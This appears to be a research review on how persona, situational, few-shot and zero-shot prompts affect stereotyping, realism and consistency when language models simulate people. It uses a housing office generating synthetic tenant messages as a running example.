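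Realism and stereotyping also need separate measures. Realism is how closely the output matches what real people write, answer or do. Stereotyping is relying on traits associated with a group, whether or not they fit the individual. A prompt that made every tenant sound the same would remove stereotyped differences between groups, but the output wouldn't be realistic.

### How the persona is worded

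*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* tested nine kinds of persona prompt, combining three ways of introducing a person with three ways of signalling race and gender. The prompts assigned a role ("You are a Hispanic woman"), described someone ("Think of a Hispanic woman") or started an interview that the model continued as the interviewee. They signalled race and gender with a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"), a plain description or labelled fields ("a person of gender 'female'"). Five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 groups, covering every combination of five racial or ethnic groups and three gender identities.

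The researchers counted words that appeared significantly more often for a group than for white or male personas. Names and the interview format produced the fewest such words in all five models. They also reduced the share of Black personas described with words such as "resilience" and the share of non-white personas described with words such as "heritage".

The effect is easiest to see in the language of the responses. Every prompt was in English, but models often answered in another language when the persona was Hispanic. The table shows how often Gemma 3 27B did this in its self-descriptions.

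| Introduction | Name | Plain description | Labelled fields |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "You are ..." | 0% | 36.5% | 22.8% |
| "Think of ..." | 0% | 69.5% | 10.3% |
| Interview | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The interview format didn't help every model. Given a plain description, Llama 3.1 8B answered in another language 12.6% of the time with the interview format, compared with 8.3% with a "You are" prompt.

Using names helped less with realism than with reducing stereotyping. The researchers compared the models' survey answers with those of real Americans in eight of the groups. For OLMo 2 7B, the most accurate model, the average distance from the real answers was 0.14 with most prompts, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Interview prompts that stated the group reduced the distance to 0.12, but those that used a name left it at 0.14.

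A name may reduce stereotyping partly because the model doesn't associate it with the group. Some surnames common among Black Americans led models to write about people in France, including a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" from Paris. A model that misses the signal can neither stereotype the group nor represent it. The study also had no human self-descriptions for comparison, so its word counts are evidence about stereotyping but not realism.

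Better wording may also do little for an overconfident model. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were further from the real survey answers than random guesses were. In 88% of cases, Llama gave one option a probability above 99.9%.

### Does more detail about the person help?

Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) found in *Demographic Prompting at Scale* that adding demographic details to a persona can make a model agree less with real people. They asked five open models how a person with certain attributes would rate a text, and compared the answers with ratings from people who had those attributes. They tried every combination of the five to nine attributes recorded in each of five datasets. Their main measure of agreement, a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

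Personas helped most with ratings of toxic comments. Mistral 7B's agreement with people rose from 0.276 with no attributes to 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation. Four of the five models did best with one to three attributes, and none did best with all eight. On politeness, four models agreed most with people when the prompt gave no attributes. Adding race reduced Llama 3.2 3B's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252, although it improved some models' ratings of offensiveness.

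Part of this pattern could be luck. Eight attributes can form 56 sets of three but only one set of eight, so some set of three is far more likely to score best by chance. But luck can't explain all of it, because there are also 70 sets of four, and none of them gave a model its best result on toxic comments. All the models were small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle long lists of attributes better.

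Details that aren't demographic could be more useful. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins of real Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. The same people then took part in 19 new studies, and the researchers compared their answers with those of their twins on 164 outcomes. The main tests used GPT-4.1 with different amounts of information:

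- An empty persona contained nothing about the individual.
- A demographic persona contained 14 facts, including race and household income.
- A full persona contained all the earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text.

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the answer scale. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers distinguish one person from another.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
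|---|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic persona | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full persona was not meaningfully more accurate than the demographic one, but it was better at ranking people in the right order. Suppose two tenants rate their landlord 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time. So is a model that predicts 3 and 5, but it correctly identifies the more satisfied tenant. This difference would matter to the office if it wanted to know which tenants were unhappy, but less if it only needed the size of a typical error.

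In the study by Peng and colleagues, a summary of about 13,000 characters performed very similarly to the full persona. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that summarising lost more. It measured how much of the variation in people's answers a persona explained beyond each question's average. A demographic persona explained about 2.2%, and even the full persona explained only about 4.4%. The summary improved on the demographic persona by less than 0.6 percentage points and fell short of the full persona by about two.

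Full personas didn't make the answers varied enough either. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the demographic personas' answers (an average distance of 0.132) than to the real people's (0.252). Peng and colleagues treat this as evidence that the twins relied on demographic stereotypes, but the comparison is weak because the same model produced both sets of synthetic answers from prompts containing the same 14 facts. The distance between full and empty personas (0.175) is more informative. It suggests that demographics account for some of the change that a full persona makes, but it doesn't show whether the model gave them too much weight.

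### Does a situation leave less room for stereotypes?

The housing office's situational prompt, unlike its persona-only prompt, gives the model a problem to describe. This could plausibly make the model less likely to mention the tenant's race, but none of these studies tested that. A direct test would give the model the same persona with and without the rent problem, then count the mentions of race.

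*Is He Extroverted?* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that most of the personal details a situation calls for aren't demographic. It covers 300 choices that characters face in the sitcoms *Friends*, *Frasier* and *The Office*. Annotators already knew each character's age, gender and relationship to the person asking, and they listed what else they would need to know to predict the answer. The final lists averaged 3.5 details per choice. Personality made up 29% of the details, relationships 25%, tastes 19% and beliefs 14%. Background attributes, such as income, occupation and culture, made up only 6%.

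When Su and colleagues gave five models the same task, background attributes made up at least 12% of the details each model listed, and 40% of those listed by Llama 3.1 70B. If the office asked a model which facts to add to a tenant's profile, the model might therefore overemphasize background. However, income clearly matters more to a rent request than to most sitcom plots, and the study didn't test whether adding the missing details made simulated choices more realistic.

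Matching a persona to a situation can help a model respond to it, but it can also determine the answer. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* compared 12 models' responses with the results of 15 studies of people, using 30 tests scored from 0 to 100. Within each test, the researchers varied only the persona, which could be a list of demographics, a general biography, a biography that included attitudes to security and privacy, or one written for that test.

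The biographies written for each test had the highest average score on behaviour (58.6, compared with 56.7 for demographics alone). One test measured whether people were more willing to give real information when a website linked to its privacy policy. Personas with general privacy attitudes gave false information almost every time, with or without the link. With biographies written for the test, all 100 personas gave false information without the link, but only 21 did with it.

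On attitudes, the tailored biographies had the worst average score, 54.5, against 71.9 for biographies with general privacy attitudes. In one survey, 754 of 759 tailored personas gave the highest answer when asked whether they shredded or burned personal documents. Among personas with general attitudes, 461 did so, and many of the others mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. A biography that says a tenant always pays late could have a similar effect on the office's messages, because it nearly determines what the tenant will write.

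The small advantage on behaviour is also weak evidence of realism, because the scoring formula rewards exaggeration. The score rises with the ratio between the rates of a behaviour in two conditions, whatever the ratio was among people. If a change to a website raised people's disclosure from 50% to 70%, a model that matched those figures would score 54, while a model that showed a rise from 10% to 100% would score 75. The study also didn't measure stereotyping.

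Adding a situation to a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore group identity. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 made everyday choices as people of different races, gender identities or political views. Each scenario offered two reasonable options, such as reserving a childcare place through an online portal or texting the provider. The researchers excluded scenarios whose wording hinted at the group, then compared the choices of 20 personas from each group.

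The researchers collected 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In 48.6% of these, all 20 personas in at least one group made the same choice. Across 20 scenarios that offered a choice between formal and informal communication, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal option 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian personas.

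The 506 cases don't show how common such differences are, because the researchers could have the model replace a scenario up to three times if it produced no significant difference. At their significance threshold, four attempts would produce a false positive for up to about 19% of the 804 combinations of activity and attribute they tested. They kept far more cases than that, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them. But the study had no persona-only condition and didn't compare the model's choices with real people's, so it can't show whether a situation strengthens or weakens stereotyping, or whether the differences are larger than those among real people.

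The stereotypes may also have come from the personas, because a model wrote their names, backgrounds, personalities and preferences. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max reproduced the order of the groups in more than 92% of the 306 scenarios tested, but they used the same personas and may have been responding to the same stereotyped biographies.

Alexander and colleagues also found that people can mistake stereotypes for realism. They asked 500 US adults which differences most deserved review. In one scenario, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it was what a woman would do. If the office asked staff whether its invented messages "seemed realistic", staff might approve the ones that matched their own assumptions.

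### Earlier answers from the same person

Examples can come from the person the model is simulating or from other people. If the office uses a tenant's earlier message to generate that tenant's next one, any race or income the model copies will be correct, though it may be irrelevant. If the example comes from another tenant, the model can give the new tenant the wrong race or income. The full personas built by Peng and colleagues are mostly of the first kind, since they consist largely of the simulated person's answers to earlier questions.

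One relevant earlier answer may add more to a prompt than a long demographic profile. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including universal basic income. The participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and rated it again. Six models then predicted each person's second rating from the first rating, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality.

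When given the real first rating, five of the six models showed no significant tendency to predict second ratings that were too high or too low. When the models had to invent the first rating too, all six produced second ratings that differed systematically from people's. Removing demographics and personality while keeping the real first rating had no consistent effect in the three models tested.

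This comparison unfairly favors the first rating, because people often kept the same view after reading the comments, so a model could do fairly well just by repeating that rating. Individual predictions can also be inaccurate even when a model doesn't err in one direction overall. GPT-5 Mini's predictions were typically wrong by 0.82 points, but its average difference from people was only 0.01 points because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

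A model may still overuse demographics when the prompt includes a person's real earlier answer. In an exploratory analysis by Pohl and colleagues, ethnicity and education helped predict how GPT-5.2's simulated people changed their views, but not how the real people did. The office might therefore get better results if it includes a tenant's earlier message but leaves out the tenant's race.

Fully synthetic respondents have no real earlier answers, but a model can use the answers it has already generated for them. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) did this in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, using six models and 100 questions from each of two US surveys. Each prompt contained demographic attributes and up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers, so that the answers would fit together as one person's views.

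The researchers tested whether the synthetic group contained someone similar to each real respondent. Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, is

coverage gap = distance from real people to their nearest synthetic respondent / distance from real people to their nearest other real person.

Both distances are 95th percentiles, so the measure depends mostly on people who are hard to match. Suppose 95% of real tenants have another real tenant within a distance of 0.30, and 95% have a synthetic tenant within 0.36. The coverage gap is then 0.36/0.30, or 1.2. A second sample of real people would score about 1.

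The models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the other. A simple program that picked each answer separately from the real distribution did better, scoring 1.16 and 1.25. The program doesn't account for any connection between one person's answers, but it has the advantage of using the real frequency of each answer.

Including all the respondent's earlier answers, instead of up to three, reduced the gap for every model on both surveys. The result was significantly better than the simple program's in only two of those 12 cases. So more examples made the synthetic group more realistic, but not a good substitute for real people. Some models, including Llama 3.3 70B, mostly produced respondents close to common real profiles and left unusual people without a match.

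Kumagae and Kaneko didn't measure stereotyping. Using invented answers as examples could make stereotyping worse, because the model would use a stereotyped first answer as an example for later ones. If an early answer portrayed a low-income tenant as distrusting officials, the model might continue that theme through the rest of a survey. This prediction follows from how models copy examples, but it needs testing.

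### Examples from other people

Examples from other people are useful when the model needs to learn a standard, such as what counts as an urgent message. *Team Prisma at GSI:detect* (Zaghi, 2026) compared examples with personas in a competition at EVALITA 2026, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether short Italian texts contained gender stereotypes, and rated the strength and type of those stereotypes.

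Four prompts each gave the model a persona and no examples. The personas were similar in age, gender and education to the people who had labelled the texts, but their personalities and values were invented. The few-shot prompt had no persona but included 35 labelled texts. All the prompts contained the same guidelines. The table gives the results on 810 new texts, including a run that combined the judgments from the four persona prompts.

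| Measure | Personas | 35 examples | Human labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Texts said to contain a stereotype | 17–29% | 83% | 70% |
| Error in strength (1 = always guessing the average) | 2.04–2.24 | 0.70 | |
| Score for identifying the type (F1) | 0.17–0.29 | 0.61 | |

The examples worked far better than the personas, and the few-shot prompt ranked first in the competition at identifying the type of stereotype. Labelled texts give a model direct evidence of how an annotator applies the labels, which is hard to infer from the annotator's age and education.

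With the few-shot prompt, the model also labeled too many texts as containing stereotypes, possibly because of the mix of examples. Zaghi used five texts for each of six types of stereotype and five with no stereotype, so 30 of the 35 examples, or 86%, contained one. The model reported stereotypes in 83% of the test texts, which is closer to 86% than to the actual 70%. One result can't establish that the model copied the rate from the examples, but repeating the test with stereotypes in 70% of them would be an easy check. The office could cause the same problem by using equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent messages as examples when few real messages are urgent.

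The comparison doesn't show that personas made the model worse, because there was no zero-shot prompt without a persona. The randomness settings also differed between prompts. And the task was to recognise stereotypes in other people's writing, so success doesn't mean a model given examples would avoid stereotypes in its own writing.

### What each format gains and risks

The formats supply different information, so the best choice for the office depends on what its prompt lacks.

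| What the prompt contains | What it can add | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A persona that states demographics | Some ability to tell people apart | Stereotyped language, and less agreement with people as attributes accumulate |
| A persona signalled by a name | Less stereotyped self-descriptions | The model may infer the wrong group or miss the signal |
| A persona in interview form | Less stereotyped self-descriptions and, in the best model tested, slightly more realistic survey answers | The benefit varies by model |
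| A situation | A reason to write and details to respond to; fewer mentions of race are plausible but untested | Group identity may still affect choices, and a persona written to fit the situation can dictate the answer |
| Real earlier answers from the same person | Better distinctions between individuals | The prompt needs personal data, and answers still vary too little |
| Invented earlier answers from the same synthetic person | Closer matches to real people when the prompt includes the full history | An early stereotype could shape later answers |
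| Examples from other people | A format to follow or a standard for judgments | The model may copy other people's attributes or the examples' mix of outcomes |

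## Which prompt format gives the most consistent results?

Answers to few-shot prompts change less when the layout or wording of the instructions changes, but the evidence comes from a test that kept the same examples throughout, and other examples might have given different results. The studies below don't establish which format is more consistent across repeated runs or different ways of signalling a group, because they tested mostly zero-shot prompts. They do show how large each kind of inconsistency can be, and that consistent answers are often wrong.

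### Repeated runs

Chen and colleagues tested consistency by sending models the same persona prompts twice. Each prompt listed a respondent's demographics and asked for one answer to a survey question. On the US survey, 1.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 2.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's changed between runs. Both models exaggerated the differences between groups, so repeating the survey would mostly have reproduced the exaggeration.

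*Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, describes a longer test by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr. They ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with three samples of real people and 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. They checked how consistent the results for 123 survey variables were across the waves.

| Source of the answers | Average pass rate for consistency |
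|---|---:|
| Synthetic respondents generated in a simple batch | 0.59 |
| Synthetic respondents built one after another | 0.75 |
| A varied set of personas, expanded into a larger sample | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

The best synthetic method was almost as repeatable as the human samples, but average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions. Demographics and broad preferences were more repeatable than opinions of products and relationships between variables. If the housing office ran a synthetic survey every week, it might get the same share of low-income tenants each time while the link between income and satisfaction kept changing.

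Totals can also stay steady while individual answers change. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave five open models about 5,000 multiple-choice questions and 41 personas, such as "a man" and "an African person". They used 48 settings, combining four ways of stating the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures, rather than repeating one identical prompt. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token.

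Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy differed by only 1.6 percentage points on average between any two settings. But of the questions that a persona answered correctly in at least one setting, it answered only about 47% correctly in all 48. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.0 points and 22%. This test is strict, because a single wrong answer in 48 attempts fails a question. Still, a model that sorts mail could similarly mark 30 of 100 messages as urgent every time but choose different messages.

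The wording of the question caused more instability than the temperature did, and the type of persona made little difference. The best- and worst-scoring personas also changed between a stable setting and an unstable one. A researcher who used only one setting might therefore report that a model does worse when answering as a member of a particular racial group, and another researcher might fail to reproduce that result.

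The most stable temperature was 0, but always taking the likeliest token can exaggerate how often invented messages mention race.

Stereotypes can make output more consistent too. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) ran five models five times on surveys, essays, social media posts and conversations. They scored how much the expressed traits varied, from 0 for always the same trait to 1 for an even split. When Llama 3.3 70B had a persona that gave only an occupation, it scored 0.23 for occupation and 0.05 for mood, so mood varied less even though the prompt didn't mention it. The models tended to sound happy unless the prompt or a stereotype pushed them the other way, and they made sad personas more introverted. The personas didn't include race or income, but a model that always described low-income tenants as anxious would count as consistent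 on this measure.

Reusens and colleagues also found more consistent results in surveys, essays and posts than in open questions on topics such as music. A follow-up exchange made the answers to open questions slightly more consistent. This may not mean that the persona became steadier, because the exchange also gave the model more chances to express its persona and gave the judge more text to read.

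### Rewording and layout

Small changes to a prompt can change many more answers than running the same prompt again. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, 9.8% of Sonnet's answers and 10.8% of Haiku's changed on the US survey. Rewriting the list of demographics as a sentence changed about 9%. These rates are roughly four to ten times the rates for repeated runs. On the international survey, reversing the options changed 14.3% of Sonnet's answers and 22.6% of Haiku's.

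The main test of whether examples help is *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2024). The researchers gave 12 open models 2,016 gender questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say who the secretary was. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. Other versions add enough detail to answer the question.

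The researchers wrote nine versions of the prompt. One had no instruction, and the other eight paired each of four instructions with upper- or lower-case option letters. They tested each version with no examples and with four. The table shows averages over the 12 models. A format gap is the difference between a model's highest and lowest scores across the nine versions, in percentage points.

| Measure | No examples | Four examples | Models that became steadier |
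|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions whose answer changed with the format | 80% | 46% | 12 of 12 |
| Format gap in bias, unclear questions | 7.0 | 4.3 | 10 of 12 |
| Format gap in bias, clear questions | 21.6 | 12.6 | 10 of 12 |
| Format gap in accuracy, unclear questions | 8.8 | 6.3 | 7 of 12 |
| Format gap in accuracy, clear questions | 5.3 | 3.5 | 9 of 12 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for examples, because every model improved, most of them by a lot. Examples also made comparisons between models more reliable. When two formats were used to rank the models by bias on the clear questions, the lowest correlation between the rankings was 0.19 without examples and 0.67 with them.

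But nearly half of the answers still depended on the format, and some models became less consistent on some measures. For Falcon 7B Instruct, the gap in bias between formats on unclear questions grew from 4.6 to 12.5 points.

OPT-13B was the most consistent model but also one of the least useful. With examples in the prompt, 10% of its answers changed with the format, compared with 67% without them. Its accuracy was 32–34%, about what guessing among three options would give. When two clear questions formed a pair with different right answers, it gave both the same answer 97% of the time. Guessing can't explain the whole improvement in consistency, because the share of format-dependent answers also fell for Llama 2 13B Chat, from 65% to 39%, and that model had the highest accuracy on the clear questions, at 55%.

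Hida and colleagues chose examples to add as little bias as possible. They took the examples from a different category of stereotype, replaced words for people with letters such as "Y", and used the same four examples in the same order. The result therefore applies to neutral examples in a multiple-choice test, and is weak evidence about sample messages that mention a tenant's race.

The models in that study date from 2022 and 2023. Newer studies mostly measure accuracy, but one supports a likely reason for the improvement, that examples show a model how to format its answer. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 out of 1 without examples on a task with four possible labels. Its score was much higher with one example, which suggests that the model could already do the task but didn't answer in the required format. With eight examples, the score fell back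 to 0.55 and malformed answers returned. GPT-4o mini gave no malformed answers with any number of examples, and its score rose from 0.84 with none to 0.90 with eight.

Some synthetic surveys also produce badly formatted responses. When Chen and colleagues asked models for a probability for every possible answer on the international survey, 40% of Haiku's responses and 85% of Llama 3.1 8B's were unusable. Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B produced no unusable responses. Showing the smaller models one correctly formatted response might help, but the study didn't test prompts with examples.

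Adding examples can also make results depend on the character that separates them, which a zero-shot prompt doesn't have. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only this character can move accuracy by 30 percentage points.

The number of examples can also change the results. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested six models on sorting patients' messages by how soon they need care, a task much like the housing office's. The average F1 score was 0.351 without examples, 0.356 with four and 0.406 with twelve. But Llama 3.1 8B did worse with four examples than with none, and Qwen3 8B did best with four. The researchers also warn that a prompt with a better score may shift the balance between overestimating and underestimating urgency.

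### Different ways of signalling the same group

A tenant might state their race, or the housing office might infer it from their name or how they write. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether such cues have the same effect. They used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks for medical, legal or salary advice, and chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender. The cues were a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation with a real person from the group, and, for race, a version of the question in African American English.

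For each cue, the researchers measured how adding it changed the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. They then correlated the changes from different cues across questions. If two cues for the same racial group always had the same effect, their correlation would be 1.

| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---:|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
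| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other cues | about 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

The low figure for dialect may partly be due to noise, because each question had only one dialect version but hundreds of versions with names. Dialect also changes the wording of the request, while the other cues only add something before it.

The cue often changed the conclusion about bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured white users, by more than chance would easily explain. A study with only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial difference 32.4% of the time, and about the direction of the gender difference 22.6% of the time, though the majority isn't necessarily right. These figures ignore the size of the differences, and with so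 many prompts even a small difference can be statistically reliable.

Answers changed in almost the same way for Black and white users when the type of cue was the same (a correlation of 0.98), but less similarly within one group when the type of cue differed (0.66). Tonneau and colleagues conclude that how a prompt signals identity affects a model's answers more than which group it signals. Part of this pattern may be unrelated to identity, because simply adding a note or a long conversation can change answers for both groups.

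The models also identified race from some cues much more often than from others. When asked to guess the user's race, Llama and GPT-5.2 identified Black users more than 99% of the time from an explicit label, but less than 2% of the time from an earlier conversation. OLMo never identified users of African American English as Black, yet that cue produced larger racial differences in OLMo than in the other two models. A model can therefore treat two tenants differently because of how they write, even if it guesses the same race for both.

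Much of the correlation between cues in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (0.91–0.96) probably comes from questions that nearly every model answers "yes" to, whoever asks. The paper compared the models' results without subtracting the results for prompts that had no cue, so it may not disagree as much as it first seems to.

The study's comparisons between groups varied much more. It tested six cues on seven models and looked for significant differences by race, gender or age in eight tasks, for 24 comparisons per cue. A name in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions, produced a significant difference in only one of the 24. A statement such as "I am Black" in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of them. Real conversation histories produced differences in nine, and another cue led to exactly the same findings in only two of those nine.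 On moral judgments and political writing, the difference between Black and white users went in opposite directions for conversation histories and explicit statements.

Neither study added worked examples to its prompts, so neither can show whether examples would make the cues more interchangeable. The earlier conversations came from other exchanges and didn't demonstrate the task.

### A profile or a conversation

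In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts containing a block of demographic facts with prompts containing a conversation based on the same profile. They asked seven models to answer 55 questions about values in the role of 1,000 respondents to an international survey. The profiles included education, occupation and socioeconomic status, but not race. GPT-5 played the respondents in invented conversations about careers and investments.

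The researchers measured how often synthetic respondents' answers were closer to their group's typical answers than the real person's were. Among real people, the expected rate is about 50%. The rate averaged 66.2% with a profile and 43.8% with a conversation. It was lower with a conversation in every model, dropping from 80.8% to 32.4% in GPT-5.1.

A model's answers can move away from a group's typical answers without getting closer to the individual's. The table shows the average correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and those of the person it was simulating.

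| Information in the prompt | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.584 |
| Demographic profile | 0.613 |
| Career conversation | 0.539 |
| Investment conversation | 0.574 |

GPT-5.1 was less stereotyped when given a conversation, but it matched people less well than it did with no information about them. Three of the other six models also did worse with both kinds of conversation than with no information. The invented conversations contained details that the real respondents never gave, which may have misled the models.

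In a smaller test using 80 real conversations, answers from all four models moved further from the typical answers for a group, and three models showed this clearly. But the test didn't measure whether the answers moved closer to those of the people in the conversations.

Profile-based answers were very repeatable. Across five runs of GPT-5.1 on 25 people, the average correlation had a standard deviation of only 0.004. But the same prompt format moved the answers for about four in five respondents closer to those of their group, so the office could repeat the test many times without noticing that the answers had lost much of the variety among its tenants.

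### Two sets of examples, two stable answers

Examples specify details that an instruction leaves open. Once a prompt shows ten messages of similar length and layout, it may matter little whether the instruction says "write" or "compose". But the examples also influence how often the output mentions race, and the output can look just as consistent when the prompt writer didn't intend that influence.

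Suppose 30% of the office's old messages mention race, and two employees each draw ten at random to use as examples. Set A has five messages that mention race, and Set B has only one. Neither draw is unusual, since the chance of getting five or more is about 15%, and so is the chance of getting one or none.

Suppose also that the model follows the Bayesian formula for mention rates, with a prior worth ten messages, one of which mentions race. The expected rate is (1 + 5)/20, or 30%, with Set A and (1 + 1)/20, or 10%, with Set B. Three runs of 1,000 messages each might look like this:

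| Examples | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Set A | 30.4% | 29.1% | 31.2% |
| Set B | 9.2% | 10.6% | 10.3% |

Each employee could truthfully report a stable result, even though one rate is three times the other. Set A's rate matches the 30% in the old messages only because the set's extra mentions of race offset the model's low starting rate, so the same ten examples might not produce 30% with a different model.

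The average rate over all possible random draws of ten is 20%. The standard deviation is 7.2 percentage points between sets but only about 1.2 between runs with the same set, so the choice of examples accounts for about 97% of the variance. Running Set A another hundred times would give the office a very precise estimate for that set but almost no information about the results with other examples.

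### What a fair test would vary

Many tests leave out this source of variation. Hida and colleagues used one set of four examples, and *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used 100, 200 or 300 examples but kept them fixed during the evaluation. Large random sets differ less from one another. In the office's case, the share of examples that mention race would have a standard deviation of 14.5 points in sets of ten and 2.6 points in sets of 300. But a single large set still has only one order, and it can't correct a skew in the collection it came from. Guo and colleagues varied the examples in their emotion test, and the amount of bias changed with the examples chosen.

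The choice of instructions can also favour one format. To test whether examples reduce sensitivity to wording, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) took the two templates that disagreed most without examples and added one, two or three examples. This is a reasonable way to study the worst case, but it favours few-shot prompts because some of the pair's disagreement is probably due to chance and would shrink on new questions even without examples.

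A fairer test for the housing office could work like this:

1. Draw 20 sets of examples from the same collection by a stated rule, and put each set in several orders.
2. Write several versions of the instruction, and use the same versions for the few-shot and zero-shot prompts.
3. Run every combination with several random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.
4. Report separately how much the results change between sets, orders, instructions and seeds, along with the worst set.
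5. Compare the results with real tenants' messages, so that a prompt can't win just by repeating the same mistake.

With the invented figures above, the average mention rate across 20 sets would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. To isolate the effect of race, the office could also make a copy of each set with only the mentions of race removed. If the prompts signal race, the test should include both names and explicit labels.

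An office that will always use the same ten examples doesn't need to know how other sets would behave. It can test its prompt with new seeds and instructions, and check the output against real messages. But the results would apply only to those ten examples, so the office couldn't use them to claim that few-shot prompts in general are more consistent.

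## Which zero-shot methods give more balanced outputs?

The most dependable way to get the right share of each group is to have an ordinary program choose each person's attributes before the model writes, though the model may still stereotype the people it writes about. When the model is making decisions about people, removing the attribute from the prompt works better than telling the model to ignore it. Instructions to be balanced or equitable have mixed results, and one such instruction made models mention race and income far more often.

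### Choosing a target

Suppose the housing office's tenants are 30% Black and 70% white, and a model writes 40 messages from Black tenants and 60 from white ones. The set is halfway between the real shares and equal shares, 10 points from each, so moving it closer to one moves it further from the other. A request for "balanced" messages doesn't specify which of the two is the target.

Zheng and colleagues divide the choice of a target into four decisions. For the office, they would be:

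1. Decide what the messages are for and what counts as one output. Here, each output is one message for testing the sorting system.
2. Decide whose representation matters, and why. It could be the people who write to the office, all its tenants or everyone in the city.
3. Decide how to divide the shares. Giving every person equal weight leads to population shares, and giving every category equal weight leads to equal shares.
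4. Choose the categories and the data that turn the rule into numbers.

For invented chief executives, the researchers prefer women's share of US residents to their share of current chief executives as the benchmark. They argue that workforce figures suit a simulation of the workforce, but that using them in fiction would turn the results of past hiring into a standard. Their preference assumes that invented characters should reflect the residents of the place named in the prompt. The researchers state this assumption openly, and a critic could reject it.

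The choice of target can greatly change a bias score. In 51,840 outputs from six models, Zheng and colleagues measured how far the mix of race, religion and sexual orientation was from population shares, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescoring the same outputs against equal shares changed the scores for individual combinations of place, role and attribute by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, depending on the model. The models' overall scores changed much less because some individual scores rose while others fell.

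The office might need different targets for different tests. Population shares are better for estimating how many real messages the system will missort, while equal shares are better for comparing groups, especially small ones. Suppose the system missorts 20% of messages and one group makes up 5% of tenants. In a set of 100 messages with population shares, the difference in error rates between that group and everyone else would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points. With 50 messages from that group and 50 from everyone else, the standard error would be 8 points.

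### Asking for equal shares in words

In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) asked three models for stories about people at work, with each request covering 24 stories about one of 25 occupational groups. The plain prompt asked only for a gender and an ethnicity in every story. The second prompt asked for "an equal and balanced proportion of ethnicities and genders". The researchers avoided the words "fair" and "unbiased" because GPT-4 defined "unbiased" in several ways, including free of stereotypes and demographically representative.

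Their own method, called BAME, adds the model's explanations:

1. Generate stories with the plain prompt and count the characters by gender and ethnicity.
2. Show the model the counts and ask it to explain them.
3. Ask for new stories with equal shares, and include the explanation in the prompt.

The table shows the percentage of occupational groups with exactly 12 women and 12 men.

| Model | Plain prompt | Request for equal shares | BAME |
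|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

The simple request helped all three models, but adding the explanations helped only Claude further. With BAME, GPT-4 Turbo wrote about more women than men in 68% of the groups.

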